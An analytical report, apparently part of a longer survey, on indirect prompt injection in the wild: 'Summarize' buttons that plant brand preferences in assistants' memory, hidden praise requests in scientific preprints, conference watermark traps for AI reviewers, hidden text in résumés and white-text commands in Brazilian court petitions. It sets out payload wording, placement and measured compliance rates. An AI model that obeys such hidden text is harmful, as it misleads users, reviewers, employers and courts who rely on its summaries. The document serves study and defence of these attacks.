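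A user who clicks "Summarize" and also gets a preference stored in the assistant's memory has agreed only to the summary. This is close enough to indirect injection to include with the other cases, even though the text reaches the model by an unusual route. It would be a stretch to call it an injection if the user read the full request before sending it, because they would then have agreed to all of it.

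Microsoft warns that instructions in a document, email or web page can also alter an assistant's memory when it processes them, without a special link. *MEMORY Wins All* describes an earlier attack on a recommendation system, DrunkAgent, in which an item's description contained instructions to keep a promotional phrase. The system's agent stored the phrase, which continued to promote the item in later recommendations. DrunkAgent was a research attack, whereas the companies in Microsoft's data used links that users had to click.

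### From a ranking to a recommendation

The buttons come from search engine optimisation (SEO), the business of getting pages to rank highly in search results. Yesilyurt (2025), in *Why "AI Share Buttons" Might Be the Smartest Growth Hack*, introduced the method as "SEO for AI memory" after struggling with falling traffic from Google. He called it CiteMET and offered a free link generator. He suggested that shops spread the links before Black Friday, so that customers' assistants would already have the brand in memory when asked what to buy. He also recommended putting the buttons in newsletters, which may be one reason Microsoft found them in email.

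An older SEO trick was to fill a page with popular search terms in white text on a white background, so that search engines would index them but visitors wouldn't notice. Google bans this, along with text positioned off-screen or set at zero size, and may lower a site's ranking or remove it from the results. Many payloads on ordinary web pages are hidden in the same ways.

Hidden keywords could move a page up a list, but the searcher still saw the competing pages and knew that each presented its owner's view. Search Engine Journal describes the change as a shift from where a company ranks to what a model concludes about it. The assistant can present a planted preference as its own recommendation, without showing competitors or who supplied the opinion. In Microsoft's test, the site's praise of itself was saved as a user preference, in an entry that described the site as the user's preferred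 source. As with the fake betting site, the attacker only needs the user to believe the answer.

A search engine can also find white text on a page and demote the site for everyone, whereas outsiders can't see a preference saved in one person's account. Search Engine Land presents the buttons' narrow reach as an advantage, since they don't alter anybody else's results. That does limit the damage from each click, but it means the user has to detect the saved preference and has no particular reason to check. Microsoft compares the practice to adware as well as to SEO, because it persists on the user's side and keeps promoting the same brand without clear consent.

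On 15 May 2026, according to PPC Land (2026), Google clarified that its existing spam rules also apply to AI-generated answers in Search. Schwartz, in *Google confirms spam policies apply to AI Overviews and AI Mode*, prints the old and new definitions, and the new one adds attempts to manipulate "generative AI responses in Google Search". This might cover links that open Google's AI Mode, such as those in Yesilyurt's instructions, but it wouldn't cover an entry in ChatGPT's memory.

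### Little evidence of success

The 50 requests were certainly planted, but it is unclear how many any assistant read. Microsoft gives companies a search that matches suspicious links to recorded clicks, though it publishes no results from running the search itself.

The only success in the post is Microsoft's own demonstration, in which a button on a made-up site called productivityhub opened Perplexity. The Decoder describes the resulting memory entry, dated 29 January 2026, which recorded the site as the preferred source for productivity advice. So at least one assistant would save a preference from a link. The demonstration doesn't include a later conversation in which the assistant recommends the site, and a saved preference might have little effect on answers about other topics.

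In Microsoft's most striking example, a hypothetical finance chief commits millions to a cloud provider because of a link clicked weeks earlier. The post then says "This isn't a thought experiment", but it offers evidence only of attempts to plant recommendations. Microsoft says the effectiveness of these attempts varied between assistants and changed over time, but gives no success rates.

Sellers of the method have mostly offered traffic figures. Yesilyurt published screenshots of visits from ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity. Markee gives more detail for Leite's Culinaria, a food blog that added AI buttons and written summaries in June 2025. Its visits from ChatGPT rose from 232 to 1,835 between one November-to-March period and the next. The later figure is still only about 12 visits a day, and growth in the use of ChatGPT could account for much of the increase. It is also impossible to tell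 from visit counts whether an assistant remembered the blog or found it in a search.

The blog's readers used the buttons mostly for help with cooking, clicking 5,416 times for ingredient substitutions and 745 times for a recipe summary. Markee says there is currently no evidence that the buttons directly increase how often AI systems cite a site at scale.

Assistant makers are in the best position to measure the effect, because they could count saved entries that praise a company in these stock phrases. Microsoft, which makes Copilot, gives no such count in its post.

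### What the makers changed

Microsoft says it filters known injection patterns in Copilot and lets users view and delete saved memories. In several cases it could no longer reproduce previously reported behaviour, but it doesn't identify those cases or say when the behaviour stopped.

There is little evidence about the other assistants. In *AI Memory Poisoning in the Wild*, an undated web demonstration, Giri reports that Claude displayed a warning and didn't send the request. He also reports that Google and Microsoft had restricted prefilled requests in Gemini and Copilot, while ChatGPT, Grok and Mistral's assistant still ran them without warning. Giri doesn't say how many times he tried each assistant. His instructions tell visitors to press send themselves, which seems to conflict with his claim that three of the assistants run the request automatically. The results may well be out of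 date.

If Giri is right about Claude, its approach deals with the main problem while keeping the feature useful. A reader can still open a prefilled recipe question, but can delete the sentence about trusted sources before sending it. This depends on the reader noticing the sentence, so a separate confirmation before the assistant saves anything would be safer.

### The sellers' defence

After Microsoft's report, de Wet (2026) reported in *Microsoft found an LLM attack in the wild* that CiteMET's creator, Yesilyurt, said "remember" was never meant to be coercive. In 2025, Yesilyurt had himself asked whether the method was gaming the system, and answered yes and no. He argued that every indexed website already feeds language models, and that the buttons only give the site's owner control over how the content is introduced.

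Berry (2025), in *CiteMET grows your LLM traffic with AI share URL buttons*, argues for the code library that LLMrefs maintains. He stresses that the user starts the process and gets a useful summary, and he compares the method to building an email list. He also advises against telling a model to ignore its earlier instructions, but his stated reason is that AI platforms detect and ignore such prompts.

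The email comparison leaves out consent. People who join a mailing list normally know they are joining it, but they can't tell from a "Summarize" label that clicking the button also recommends a company to their assistant. Search Engine Journal made this criticism before Microsoft's report, calling the buttons a bad experience for users because nothing in the link revealed the request to ChatGPT's memory.

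Markee's defence is more careful. He agrees that hidden instructions are deceptive, and defends only requests that users can see and then run, edit or ignore, which he thinks are closer to bookmarks than to injections. A button labelled "Remember this site" would largely meet that standard. But his model example, from a cooking site, is a request for the assistant to associate the site with expertise in air fryer cod. Unlike a bookmark, this also saves a judgement about the site that the reader may have no basis for making. The risk is small for a recipe, but the same wording on a health or investment site could affect decisions about treatment or savings.

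Search Engine Journal's *Microsoft* said in February 2026 that it was unclear whether AI platforms would treat the practice as a policy violation. Yesilyurt has continued to write for machines. In a follow-up, he described adding an "AI Learning Note" to the end of every post. The note resembles the reputation text on other web pages. The text version of his original article now ends with an optional poll for AI agents that includes a question about whether they would cite the page.

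## Hidden instructions in scientific papers and job applications

People who judge scientific papers or job applications may ask an AI system for help. In July 2025, Nikkei Asia's *'Positive review only'* (2025) reported that some researchers were hiding text meant for such systems in their papers. Nikkei found it in 17 preprints on arXiv, where researchers post manuscripts before peer review, in which other experts judge them for a journal or conference. The lead authors came from 14 institutions in eight countries, including Waseda University in Japan and KAIST in South Korea. According to The Japan Times, most of the papers were in computer science, and the text was in white or very small type.

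Ten days later, the journal Nature reported that its own search had found 18 such preprints. Smithsonian Magazine's *Some Researchers Are Hiding Secret Messages in Their Papers* says their authors came from 44 institutions in 11 countries. That is about three times as many institutions as Nikkei found, but Nikkei counted only the lead authors' institutions, while Nature seems to have counted every author's.

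### Eighteen manuscripts, six texts

*Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (Lin, 2025) also lists 18 manuscripts with hidden instructions, found by searching for stock phrases, and sorts the instructions into four types.

| Type | What the text asks for | Manuscripts |
|---|---|---:|
| Positive review | Praise, in some versions with no negatives at all | 10 |
| Acceptance | A recommendation to accept, with the reasons supplied | 3 |
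| Combined | Both of the above | 2 |
| Detailed outline | A list of strengths to stress and trivial faults to mention | 3 |

The 18 manuscripts contain only six different texts, and seven manuscripts have the same one. Lin thinks this suggests that researchers shared the wording. *Hey, Neurips and ICML. Time to do some scraping of your submissions* (Statistical Modeling, Causal Inference, and Social Science) traces the idea to a Twitter post by Jonathan Lorraine in November 2024 and a paper that Rui Ye and colleagues posted on 2 December. Lorraine and Ye's group were trying to expose the weakness. One of the affected preprints dates from that same December, so if the idea came from there, at least one group adopted it quickly. Schneier (2025), in *Hiding Prompt Injections in Academic Papers*, considers the practice an obvious extension of a trick that job applicants were already using.

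Lin found no cases on four other preprint sites or in published papers, but the real number could be much higher than 18. Authors gain most from planting the text in the copy that reviewers receive, and they can remove it before posting a public version. Only the conferences and journals have the review copies. The blog post that traced the idea asked ICML and NeurIPS, two of the largest machine-learning conferences, to scan their submissions for hidden instructions.

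### A trap that asks for praise

According to The Decoder, one author, a professor at KAIST, called the hidden text inappropriate and planned to withdraw the paper, while another, from Waseda, defended it as a counter to "lazy reviewers" who use AI. Search Engine Journal describes a third paper whose authors quietly replaced it with a clean version and noted that they had corrected improper content. *Positive Reviews ein KI-nderspiel*, an article on the German medical site DocCheck, reports that many research institutions reacted sharply and some preprints were withdrawn.

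Many journals and conferences forbid reviewers to give manuscripts to an AI system, and the Waseda defence rests on these bans. Where they apply, the hidden text can affect only a reviewer who breaks them. ICML rejected this argument. *LLM Usage and Manipulation in Peer Review* (Blog of the APA, 2025) quotes ICML as saying that an author who offers a reviewer a bribe is guilty of misconduct even though the reviewer isn't supposed to take it.

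Lin replies that a real trap would use an instruction that exposes the AI system without helping the author, such as an order to review a different paper, and wouldn't request praise. All 18 manuscripts contain requests that would benefit their authors.

The texts would also make poor traps because an author who receives a glowing review can't be sure whether it came from an AI system or from a reviewer who liked the paper. If the text lists reasons for the AI system to give for acceptance, the review might contain recognisable wording, but the author would still have to complain about a review that recommends accepting their own paper.

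The Blog of the APA interviewed an author who had hidden an instruction to AI reviewers in a paper after getting what looked like AI-written reviews and no support from the editors. The interviewer asked about using a neutral instruction instead, such as telling the AI to refuse the review or supply a risotto recipe. The author hadn't thought of that at the time but would prefer it in hindsight, partly because it might not risk rejection. Calling the hidden text "cheating" leaves out the author's grievance, although the author didn't design it as a neutral test.

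In an earlier version of *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, Lin treated the practice as a new form of research misconduct. The published version classifies it as a questionable research practice, a less serious category that doesn't require proof of intent. That seems fair to authors who may have copied a colleague's prompt without much thought.

The trap defence also fails wherever reviewers are allowed to use AI. Lin cites a survey of 100 leading medical journals, of which 46% banned AI in peer review, 32% allowed limited use and 22% gave no guidance. The publisher Springer Nature allows some use if the reviewer discloses it. A hidden instruction that slants the AI's summary would mislead a reviewer who had followed those rules.

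### Trials with ChatGPT and Gemini

Nobody has identified a real review that the hidden text in these preprints changed. Small tests of its effect gave conflicting results. *Hidden AI prompt in academic papers proves effective*, from Cursor, the news site of Eindhoven University of Technology, describes a trial with one of the preprints. Perplexity repeated the planted recommendation. ChatGPT recognised the paper as one with a hidden prompt and called the text an integrity violation, but it became far more enthusiastic after a slight change of wording. In the tests that DocCheck mentions, ChatGPT reacted to hidden instructions, while Claude and Gemini did not. Lin found that the text had no effect when the user explicitly asked for critical comments, so a reviewer's own request can matter as much as the hidden text.

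Controlled experiments show larger effects. Lin reports that planted text raised review scores from 5.34 to 7.99 in an experiment by Rui Ye and colleagues. *Invisible Text Injection*, a medical study from May 2025, combined three models, three ways of asking for a review and four versions of a manuscript, each with and without hidden text. The hidden text made the models significantly worse at detecting scientific flaws, which is arguably more serious than a generous tone.

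The largest trials come from the University of Turin. *How to get your paper accepted by an AI reviewer* (Torrielli, Locci and colleagues, 2026) reports 5,600 trials using 100 papers from the conferences NeurIPS and ICLR, published before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The researchers added hidden text to the papers and uploaded them to ChatGPT and Gemini through the ordinary websites, as a reviewer would. ChatGPT followed the hidden text 78% of the time and Gemini 86%. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Peer Review* (Torrielli, 2025) breaks the results down by payload.

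| Payload | Who might plant it | ChatGPT | Gemini |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Write a positive review | An author | 92.88% | 85.63% |
| Write a negative review | Someone hostile to the paper | 52.75% | 79.00% |
| Refuse to write a review | A conference | 80.25% | 89.75% |
| Insert a hidden watermark | A conference | 90.25% | 88.75% |

The watermark is a phrase in which some Latin letters are replaced with identical-looking Cyrillic ones, which a program can search for. Payloads worked better at the start of a paper than at the end, by about 14 percentage points on ChatGPT and 10 on Gemini.

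In July 2026 the journal Scientometrics published a much larger version, with 42,000 outputs. Search Engine Journal reports that the payloads for positive reviews and refusals, and a fifth that sends the reviewer to an outside web address, each succeeded more than 98% of the time on both ChatGPT and Gemini. The watermark payload succeeded 94.27% of the time on ChatGPT and 88.17% on Gemini.

The two totals suggest that the team reran the whole experiment. With 100 papers, two systems and two positions in each paper, 14 versions of the payloads would produce exactly 5,600 trials. With three positions and five repeats, they would produce exactly 42,000. If so, the higher rates came from new trials, and the two systems had not become more resistant in the meantime.

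These rates are far above the 1.6% that Khodayari and colleagues measured when models summarised real web pages. Nearly all of the web payloads are commands to abandon the task, whereas Torrielli and colleagues worded theirs as internal notes or formal rules for the review the user had just requested. Advice about how to write a review contains little that would mark it as hostile to a model.

The figures for positive reviews are harder to interpret than the others, because chatbots may praise a good paper without being instructed to. Torrielli compares the steered reviews with human ones, using a program that scores the emotional tone of text from −1 to 1. ChatGPT's positive reviews averaged 0.967, against 0.827 for human reviews of accepted papers. But human reviews of rejected papers averaged 0.816, so the score is a poor guide to a reviewer's verdict. The negative reviews are better evidence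 that steering works, because they averaged 0.254 on ChatGPT and −0.007 on Gemini, well below either group of human reviews. The watermark results are clearer still, since the characters are either in the review or not.

### Conferences use the method on reviewers

ICML tried a version of the watermark in 2026. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) explains that each reviewer worked under one of two policies. Policy A banned language models entirely, while Policy B allowed reviewers to use them for understanding a paper and polishing a review. No reviewer who strongly preferred Policy B had to work under Policy A.

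For each submitted paper, the organisers picked two phrases at random from a list of 170,000 and hid an instruction in the file telling any language model to use both in its review. They caught 795 reviews, about 1% of all reviews at the conference, by 506 people who had agreed to Policy A.

Choosing the phrases at random makes it unlikely that an honest reviewer will be flagged by chance. A list of 170,000 phrases contains about 14 billion possible pairs. If a person's review happens to include ten phrases from the list, those ten make 45 pairs, and the chance that one of them is the pair chosen for that paper is about one in 320 million. Agarwal and colleagues put the chance of wrongly flagging even a single Policy A review at 0.0001. They also had a person read every flagged review, in case the reviewer had only mentioned the hidden text.

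The organisers deleted the 795 reviews and removed 51 people who had used a language model in more than half of their reviews. They also rejected 497 papers, about 2% of all submissions. They could do this because ICML requires authors to nominate a "reciprocal" reviewer for each paper and can reject the papers of anyone who fails in that duty. Of the 506 people, 398 were reciprocal reviewers for the rejected papers. (The first announcement gave the number of reciprocal reviewers as 506, and the organisers corrected it on 26 March.) Under ICML's *Peer-review Ethics*, the organisers may also name rule-breakers to other conferences that ask.

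In the stages used for the other cases, the instructions in the 2025 preprints count as planted, while these 795 payloads were also read and followed. This is strong evidence that assistants in everyday use obey hidden text in documents. Reviewers lost papers as a result, under rules they had accepted, and some of their co-authors probably lost a paper without breaking any rule.

The 1% figure understates how many Policy A reviewers used a language model. It divides violations under Policy A by all reviews, including those under Policy B, where the organisers took no action. The method also misses reviewers who rewrite the model's text, and it was public for almost the whole review period. In the organisers' tests, most models followed the instruction more than 80% of the time, so some pasted reviews would also have escaped detection.

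NeurIPS, which bans reviewers from uploading papers to chatbots, hid instructions in papers submitted to its 2026 conference. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference's use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) reports that Sören Auer, a computer scientist at Leibniz University Hannover, saw some of the hidden text after converting a paper to Word. He assumed that the authors had planted it and rejected the paper. He reversed the rejection after finding the same kind of text in a second paper and reading about it online.

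Auer thinks other reviewers may have rejected papers for the same reason and never learned of the mistake. The NeurIPS organisers tell reviewers who report the text not to penalise the paper, but reviewers who don't report it never get that advice. The 2025 scandal had taught reviewers to treat hidden text as a sign of cheating by authors, so the organisers could have expected some confusion.

The wording may also be a problem, because a person could easily write "The claims of the paper", which The Transmitter gives as one of the telltale phrases. That wouldn't matter if NeurIPS drew a random pair of phrases for each paper, as ICML did. But Sara Atito of the University of Surrey found the same prompt in all four papers she reviewed and in her own submission. If the phrases were the same too, a match would be much weaker evidence. The organisers won't discuss the details, saying that would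 make the method less effective.

Auer also objects on principle, because he thinks a trap that presumes bad faith damages the trust that peer review needs. Nihar Shah, who led the work at ICML and shared its method with NeurIPS, reports "overwhelming support" from researchers tired of pasted reviews. Torrielli points out that a model that reliably follows a conference's hidden text will also follow an author's. If developers stop models from following hidden text, neither the conferences' trap nor planted praise will work.

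To find instructions that authors have hidden, Lin recommends comparing the text stored in a file with the text a program can read from an image of the page. Anything that appears only in the file is invisible to people. A recruitment company has used a similar comparison on job applications.

### A search of 196,682 résumés

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, searched 196,682 résumés from hireEZ, which makes recruitment software. Of these, 83,277 came from hireEZ's system for matching applicants to jobs and date from July 2024 to November 2025. The other 113,405 came from the software that various employers use to manage applications and go back to July 2019.

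The researchers built two detectors. The first looks for text that a person couldn't see, such as text that is tiny or nearly the same colour as the page. The language model GPT-5 then judges whether each hidden passage is an attempt at manipulation or a formatting accident. The second detector gives a model both the page images and the extracted text, and asks it what appears only in the text. It was more precise but took 18 times as long and cost 134 times as much, so the researchers used the first for the full collection.

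To measure the error rate, the researchers ran both detectors on 62,029 résumés and checked samples by hand. All 100 sampled résumés flagged by both detectors contained hidden injections, compared with 60 of 100 flagged only by the first and 41 of 85 flagged only by the second. From this they estimate that 86.1% of the first detector's findings are correct. They also checked 100 résumés that neither detector had flagged and found no hidden injections.

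The first detector flagged 2,030 résumés, or 1.19% of the newer set and 0.91% of the older one. About 1% is a reasonable estimate of the true rate, but not a firm minimum. Zhang and colleagues call the flagged rates a conservative lower bound because the detector must miss some cases, but they don't subtract the false alarms. At 86.1% precision, about 1,750 of the 2,030 would be real, or 0.9% of the collection. The check for missed cases found none in a sample of 100, which is too small to rule out a miss rate of up to about 3%. At that rate, the detector would have missed more cases than it found.

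Other companies' figures vary widely. The Independent reports that the staffing company ManpowerGroup found hidden text in roughly 10% of the résumés it scanned with a new AI system, though its head of AI thought the share of all résumés containing it was probably in single digits. The hiring platform Greenhouse put the share of applications with such tricks at 1%. All three companies have a commercial interest in the subject, but only the hireEZ figure has a published method and error rate.

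### Mostly keywords

Zhang and colleagues classify 90.5% of the flagged hireEZ résumés in the newer set and 95.7% in the older one as "data injection", meaning they contain hidden lists of skills, work experience, qualifications or phrases copied from the job advertisement. The remaining 9.5% and 4.3% contain a hidden instruction to an AI system, such as an order to rate the candidate highly.

That comes to about 140 résumés with instructions. If only planted instructions count as indirect prompt injection, the rate is about 0.07% of the collection, or one résumé in 1,400, rather than one in 100.

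Hiding keywords is an older trick, aimed at software that searches applications for particular terms. In the older set, the share of flagged résumés was already between 0.6% and 0.8% from 2019 to 2023, mostly before employers could have used a modern language model for screening. It rose to about 1.2% in 2024 and fell to 0.67% by the second half of 2025. In the newer set, the share fell from around 1.5% to about 1.0%.

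The paper's abstract nevertheless states that the prevalence of injected résumés has increased noticeably over the past one to two years, and Search Engine Journal repeats this claim. According to the researchers' estimate for the newer set, only the number of flagged résumés per month grew, and it grew because hireEZ received more applications. Zhang and colleagues suspect that publicity about prompt injection caused the rise in 2024 and that fear of detection caused the later fall. Either explanation could be true, but they have no direct evidence for either.

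The share of instructions may have changed differently over time from that of keywords. It is twice as high in the newer set, as you would expect if applicants began writing for language models only after 2022. With so few cases and no separate trend data for instructions, it is hard to tell whether they are still becoming more common.

Hidden keywords may also work better. Many screening systems first sort a résumé into fields such as skills and education, and a stray order to hire someone may not survive that step. A hidden skill goes straight into the skills field. Nor would it help for a model to refuse instructions in documents, since the text contains none. General-purpose injection detectors missed most of these cases for the same reason. Two of the three that the researchers tried found only 5 and 7 of 100 injected résumés, while the third found 87 but flagged nearly everything else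 as well. (The comparison favours the researchers' own detectors, because they chose the 100 from cases their detectors had already found.)

Some applicants may not have known about the hidden text. Chen, one of the researchers, says in Duke University's *Thwarting Hidden Resume Hacks Targeting AI Hiring Tools* that the team doesn't assume malicious intent, because some people may have used templates that already contained the text. Hidden keywords may also be accurate, since a programmer who hides a list of tools may know how to use them all.

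### Little evidence about hiring

Zhang and colleagues didn't test whether hidden text helps anyone get a job. They had no records of what employers decided about the résumés, and they chose not to experiment on working systems. Their study shows that people planted the text. Software must have extracted some of it, but nobody knows how often a language model then changed its assessment.

*ResumeShield* (2026), a later paper on defences, summarises controlled experiments by other researchers in which hidden self-promotion improved a candidate's ranking when the candidates were of similar quality and few of them used it. The advantage collapsed when many did. This makes sense, because a candidate can rise in a ranking only if others fall, and a claim that appears in every résumé can't help the model choose between them.

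The best-known success story appears in The Star's *Recruiters use AI to scan resumes. Applicants are trying to trick it* (2025), which describes an applicant who had got only one interview with her earlier résumé. She added hidden praise that ChatGPT had helped her write, applied for about 30 jobs, and got two interviews within two days and four more over the following weeks. A medical business then hired her. The hidden text, her choice of jobs or luck could explain the change, and none of the employers has confirmed that its software followed the instruction.

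The consequences of being caught are better documented. In the same article, Natalie Park, a recruiter for the e-commerce company Commercetools, says she finds hidden text almost every week and rejects the candidates. People Matters' *Job seekers are hiding AI prompts in resumes to influence hiring decisions* describes an application for a legal compliance job at the captioning company InnoCaption that contained about 1,500 characters of white text. Search Engine Journal reports that Ya'el Courtney, a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford, found hidden text in several applications for a laboratory job in July 2026. Some of it instructed the AI system not to reveal that the instruction existed.

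These cases are known because someone found the hidden text, so they can't be used to estimate how often it works. An applicant whose hidden text succeeds has no reason to mention it, and the employer may never find out.

### Why job applicants may do it more often

The 1% figure for résumés isn't directly comparable to the web rate of about 8 pages per million, because most of those résumés contain hidden keywords rather than instructions. About 700 résumés per million contain instructions, roughly 90 times the web rate.

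Part of that gap comes from how researchers searched. The résumé detectors looked for hidden text regardless of its wording, a method that found about 19 times as many cases on GitHub as a list of phrases did. If a phrase list misses as much on the web, the true web rate would be around 150 per million and the résumé rate only about five times that, though this is a rough guess.

The remaining difference probably comes from incentives, though no study has tested this. Most owners of web pages don't know whether an AI system will read their page or what its user will want, whereas job applicants can be fairly sure that software will read their applications. *Algorithmic Monoculture in Hiring* (Smith, 2026) cites a World Economic Forum estimate that more than 90% of employers screen applicants automatically. Applicants also know what the software has to decide, and they would benefit directly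 from a better score. They can write a hidden instruction once and send it to every employer, and according to Duke University, videos and free templates show them how.

Researchers who submit papers have a similar incentive, since acceptance can matter a great deal to a career. But they can be less sure that a machine will read the manuscript, because many reviewers do the work themselves and many conferences require them to. Researchers who post a preprint also publish the hidden instructions under their own names, where anyone can find them by selecting the text. Job applicants usually send a résumé privately to a few employers, and can delete the white text after a rejection before applying elsewhere.

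## The Brazilian labour court petition of 2026

Lawyers, like job applicants, write for someone who will decide their case and may use software to get through the paperwork. According to *Justiça*, a June 2026 report in the magazine Veja, Brazil has a backlog of 83 million cases for about 19,000 judges, and roughly half of its courts now use AI day to day.

On 12 May 2026 the Third Labour Court of Parauapebas, in the northern state of Pará, fined two lawyers for hiding an instruction to AI systems in a worker's petition. Their client had operated machines and tractors on a farm. According to Lerer's *When Text Became a Weapon*, a commentary on the 15-page ruling, the client claimed to have worked there for three years without registration and wanted overtime, severance and other payments totalling R$842,500.87. The employer never answered the claim or came to the hearing. The judge, Luiz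 Carlos de Araujo Santos Junior, granted part of the claim.

The hidden text was one sentence in white capitals on a white page. It instructed any AI system to contest the petition only superficially and not challenge its documents, regardless of any other commands the system received.

### Whose AI the text addressed

Accounts differ on what the lawyers intended. Folhapress' *Juiz pune advogadas que usaram comando oculto de IA para manipular decisão* (2026) describes an attempt to make the court's AI produce favourable decisions. O Liberal's *OAB do Pará suspende advogadas que usaram 'código invisível' para enganar IA* first gives the same account but later says that the lawyers wanted to sabotage the other side's reply.

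The judge finds that the lawyers wanted any AI used by the opposing party or by the court to produce a superficial reply or a compromised draft judgment, according to a passage from the ruling in TNOnline's *Advogadas são multadas por tentativa de manipular IA para obter vantagem*.

The wording fits the opposing party much better. In Brazilian procedure a "contestação" is the defendant's written answer to a claim, and challenging documents means disputing the other side's evidence. The employer's lawyer would do both, and might well have used a chatbot, since a survey cited by Veja found that about 80% of Brazilian lawyers often use generative AI. The text doesn't ask for a ruling in the worker's favour, but a court's tool could still have picked up the instruction and accepted the worker's documents too readily in a draft, which is presumably what the judge had in mind.

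The employer never answered the petition, so there was no reply for the injected text to influence. The court's AI system is the only one known to have processed the petition, and the text was probably not written for it.

### What Galileu did with the petition

That system is Galileu, a generative AI tool that the regional labour court in Rio Grande do Sul developed and the labour courts' national council adopted nationwide. It helps judges and their staff analyse filings and draft decisions, according to Tarde's *Advogadas são condenadas e afastadas após uso de IA em ação judicial*. The council's rules require a person to supervise its use.

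Folhapress reports that, according to the ruling, Galileu identified white text on a white background while processing the petition, and the court then changed the font colour to read it. Lerer says a clerk changed the colour. TNOnline, citing the ruling, adds that Galileu issued an alert and blocked processing of the suspicious content. A Tarde attributes the same statement to the regional court and notes that the judge made his decision only after a person had checked the text.

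The accounts don't specify what "blocked" means. Galileu may have removed the hidden sentence and processed the rest of the petition, set the whole file aside, or stopped only after its language model had received the sentence. The accounts also don't specify whether the alert came from the model or from a simpler check on formatting. A check that compares text colour with page colour would catch white text whatever its wording, but it would miss an instruction in the file's metadata. If the block came before the model received the text, the case is not evidence of how the model would have responded.

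None of these accounts mentions a published log or an independent test. The claim that Galileu blocked the text comes from the court system that uses the tool. Zeller's *Brazilian Court Sanctions Lawyers for Prompt Injection in Court Filing* links to a full translation of the ruling but cites the news site G1 for the alert and the block. The detail may therefore have come from the court's statements to the press, although TNOnline attributes it to the ruling.

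In *Quando a petição vira armadilha*, Sagin, who chairs the AI committee of the Mato Grosso bar, says that, judging by public documentation, Brazilian courts' systems generally do not detect hidden text automatically. He thinks the courts rely mainly on human review and activity logs. In his account of the Parauapebas case, the court noticed "formal anomalies" in the document. This is compatible with an alert from Galileu, because his word for the court, "juízo", means the court as a whole and not only the judge.

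Galileu probably flagged the text, because several reports cite the ruling as their source for the detection, and the court could see the text after changing its colour. OECD's *Lawyer Sanctioned for Prompt Injection Attempt to Manipulate Court AI System* (2026) describes a second detection by Galileu, in Bahia, though that summary is AI-generated. The evidence that Galileu blocked the text is weaker. On the four-stage scale, the petition's text was planted and a deployed system processed the file, but there is no sign that the system followed the instruction. The judge found no concrete harm to the proceedings.

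### The fine and its legal basis

The judge fined the lawyers 10% of the amount in dispute, or R$84,250.08 (about $16,000), which they must pay jointly to the federal government. He also reported them to the Pará section of the bar and to the regional labour court's disciplinary office. He did not penalise the client, reasoning that only a lawyer may draft a petition and that a worker has neither the technical knowledge nor the access to insert such a command.

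Sagin traces the legal basis to Brazil's Code of Civil Procedure. Article 5 requires everyone in a case to act in good faith, and Article 77 lets a judge impose a fine of up to 20% of the amount in dispute for an "act against the dignity of justice". Labour courts can apply both through Article 769 of the labour code. Bad-faith litigation, the term some press reports use, is a separate offence under Article 80 of the Code of Civil Procedure, with a lower maximum fine and compensation for the other party.

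The judge held that the offence is complete as soon as a lawyer files a document containing the command, whether or not an AI system reads or obeys it. In this case the command had no effect, and the lack of harm helped keep the fine at half the maximum.

The second was a paragraph of Article 77 itself, which normally exempts lawyers from these fines and leaves their discipline to the bar. The judge held that the exemption covers only the work of representing a client, and that a lawyer who becomes an "agent of sabotage" is no longer doing that work. Sagin finds the argument solid, but it looks like the part of the ruling most open to appeal, because the exemption would protect lawyers very little if a judge could lift it whenever their conduct seemed serious enough. The bar was also able to act, and did so two days later.

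Zeller thinks the ruling may be the first anywhere on an attempt to manipulate a court's AI in this way. DOL's *Decisão judicial do Pará sobre uso de IA vira referência nos EUA* (2026) reports that it influenced a case in the United States.

### The lawyers' defence

The two lawyers, Alcina Cristina Medeiros Castro and Luanna de Sousa Alves, issued a joint statement rejecting the penalty. According to O Liberal, they denied any intention to manipulate a judicial decision and said they had tried to "protect the client from the AI itself". They pointed out that the command concerned the "contestação", which lawyers, not judges, write. They maintained that they had acted ethically and legally, and said they would appeal.

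Their point about the "contestação" answers the charge of deceiving the judge well, for the reasons given above. But it amounts to saying that they meant to weaken the other side's defence, which is hard to reconcile with a duty of good faith towards everyone in the case. Their claim about protecting the client is weaker, because an instruction meant only to keep AI away from the petition could have told the system to refuse the file, but this one told it to do the job badly. Researchers who hid requests for praise in their papers, and then called them traps for lazy reviewers, had the same problem.

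A Tarde reports that Alves, in her own statement, described herself as a former partner of Castro's who handled only civil and social security cases, and said she had no access to the file before the ruling. The judge had treated both women as signatories and had held that whoever signs a petition is responsible for everything in it.

The president of the Pará bar suspended both lawyers for 30 days on 14 May and sent the matter to its ethics tribunal. Veja reported that Alves had got her suspension reversed by mid-June because she hadn't worked on the case. That decision applied only to the suspension, not the fine. It is unclear how the promised appeal and the ethics proceedings ended.

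### Hidden text in other filings

Other cases came to light within weeks, and some were more plainly aimed at the court. *A tentativa 'invisível' de manipular a Justiça com IA que preocupa tribunais* (Tavares, 2026) describes a petition against a bank in São Paulo. It contained instructions in white text for any AI agent to waive the court fees, grant any urgent request and summon the defendant, which only a court can do. The judge asked for an explanation on 19 May. The law firm replied that many people worked on its filings and that it was investigating where the text had come from.

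In Ibirité, Minas Gerais, lawyers for another bank noticed a hidden command on the 20 pages of the opposing side's appeal for a chatbot to slant any summary against their client. The judge fined the lawyer responsible R$8,100. A lawyer interviewed by Veja said that law firms now routinely check for such text.

A judge in Sousa, Paraíba, fined a lawyer a total of R$32,800 for inserting hidden commands, PB Agora's *Advogado é multado em quase R$ 33 mil por inserir comandos ocultos* (2026) reports. The lawyer asked a higher court to suspend the penalty while he contested it. According to PB Agora's *Caso inédito* (2026), an appeal judge refused this urgent request, but the ruling did not decide the appeal itself. In July, Paraíba's bar suspended two lawyers over hidden commands in petitions. Rondônia's bar had suspended one lawyer for the same reason in June, and Rondônia Dinâmica (2026) notes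 that it acted before the court had formally notified it.

Bahia Notícias' *Petição de deputado ao TCE-PR continha instrução oculta* reports a similar case outside the ordinary courts, in which a politician's petition to the body that audits public spending in Paraná contained an instruction in small white text.

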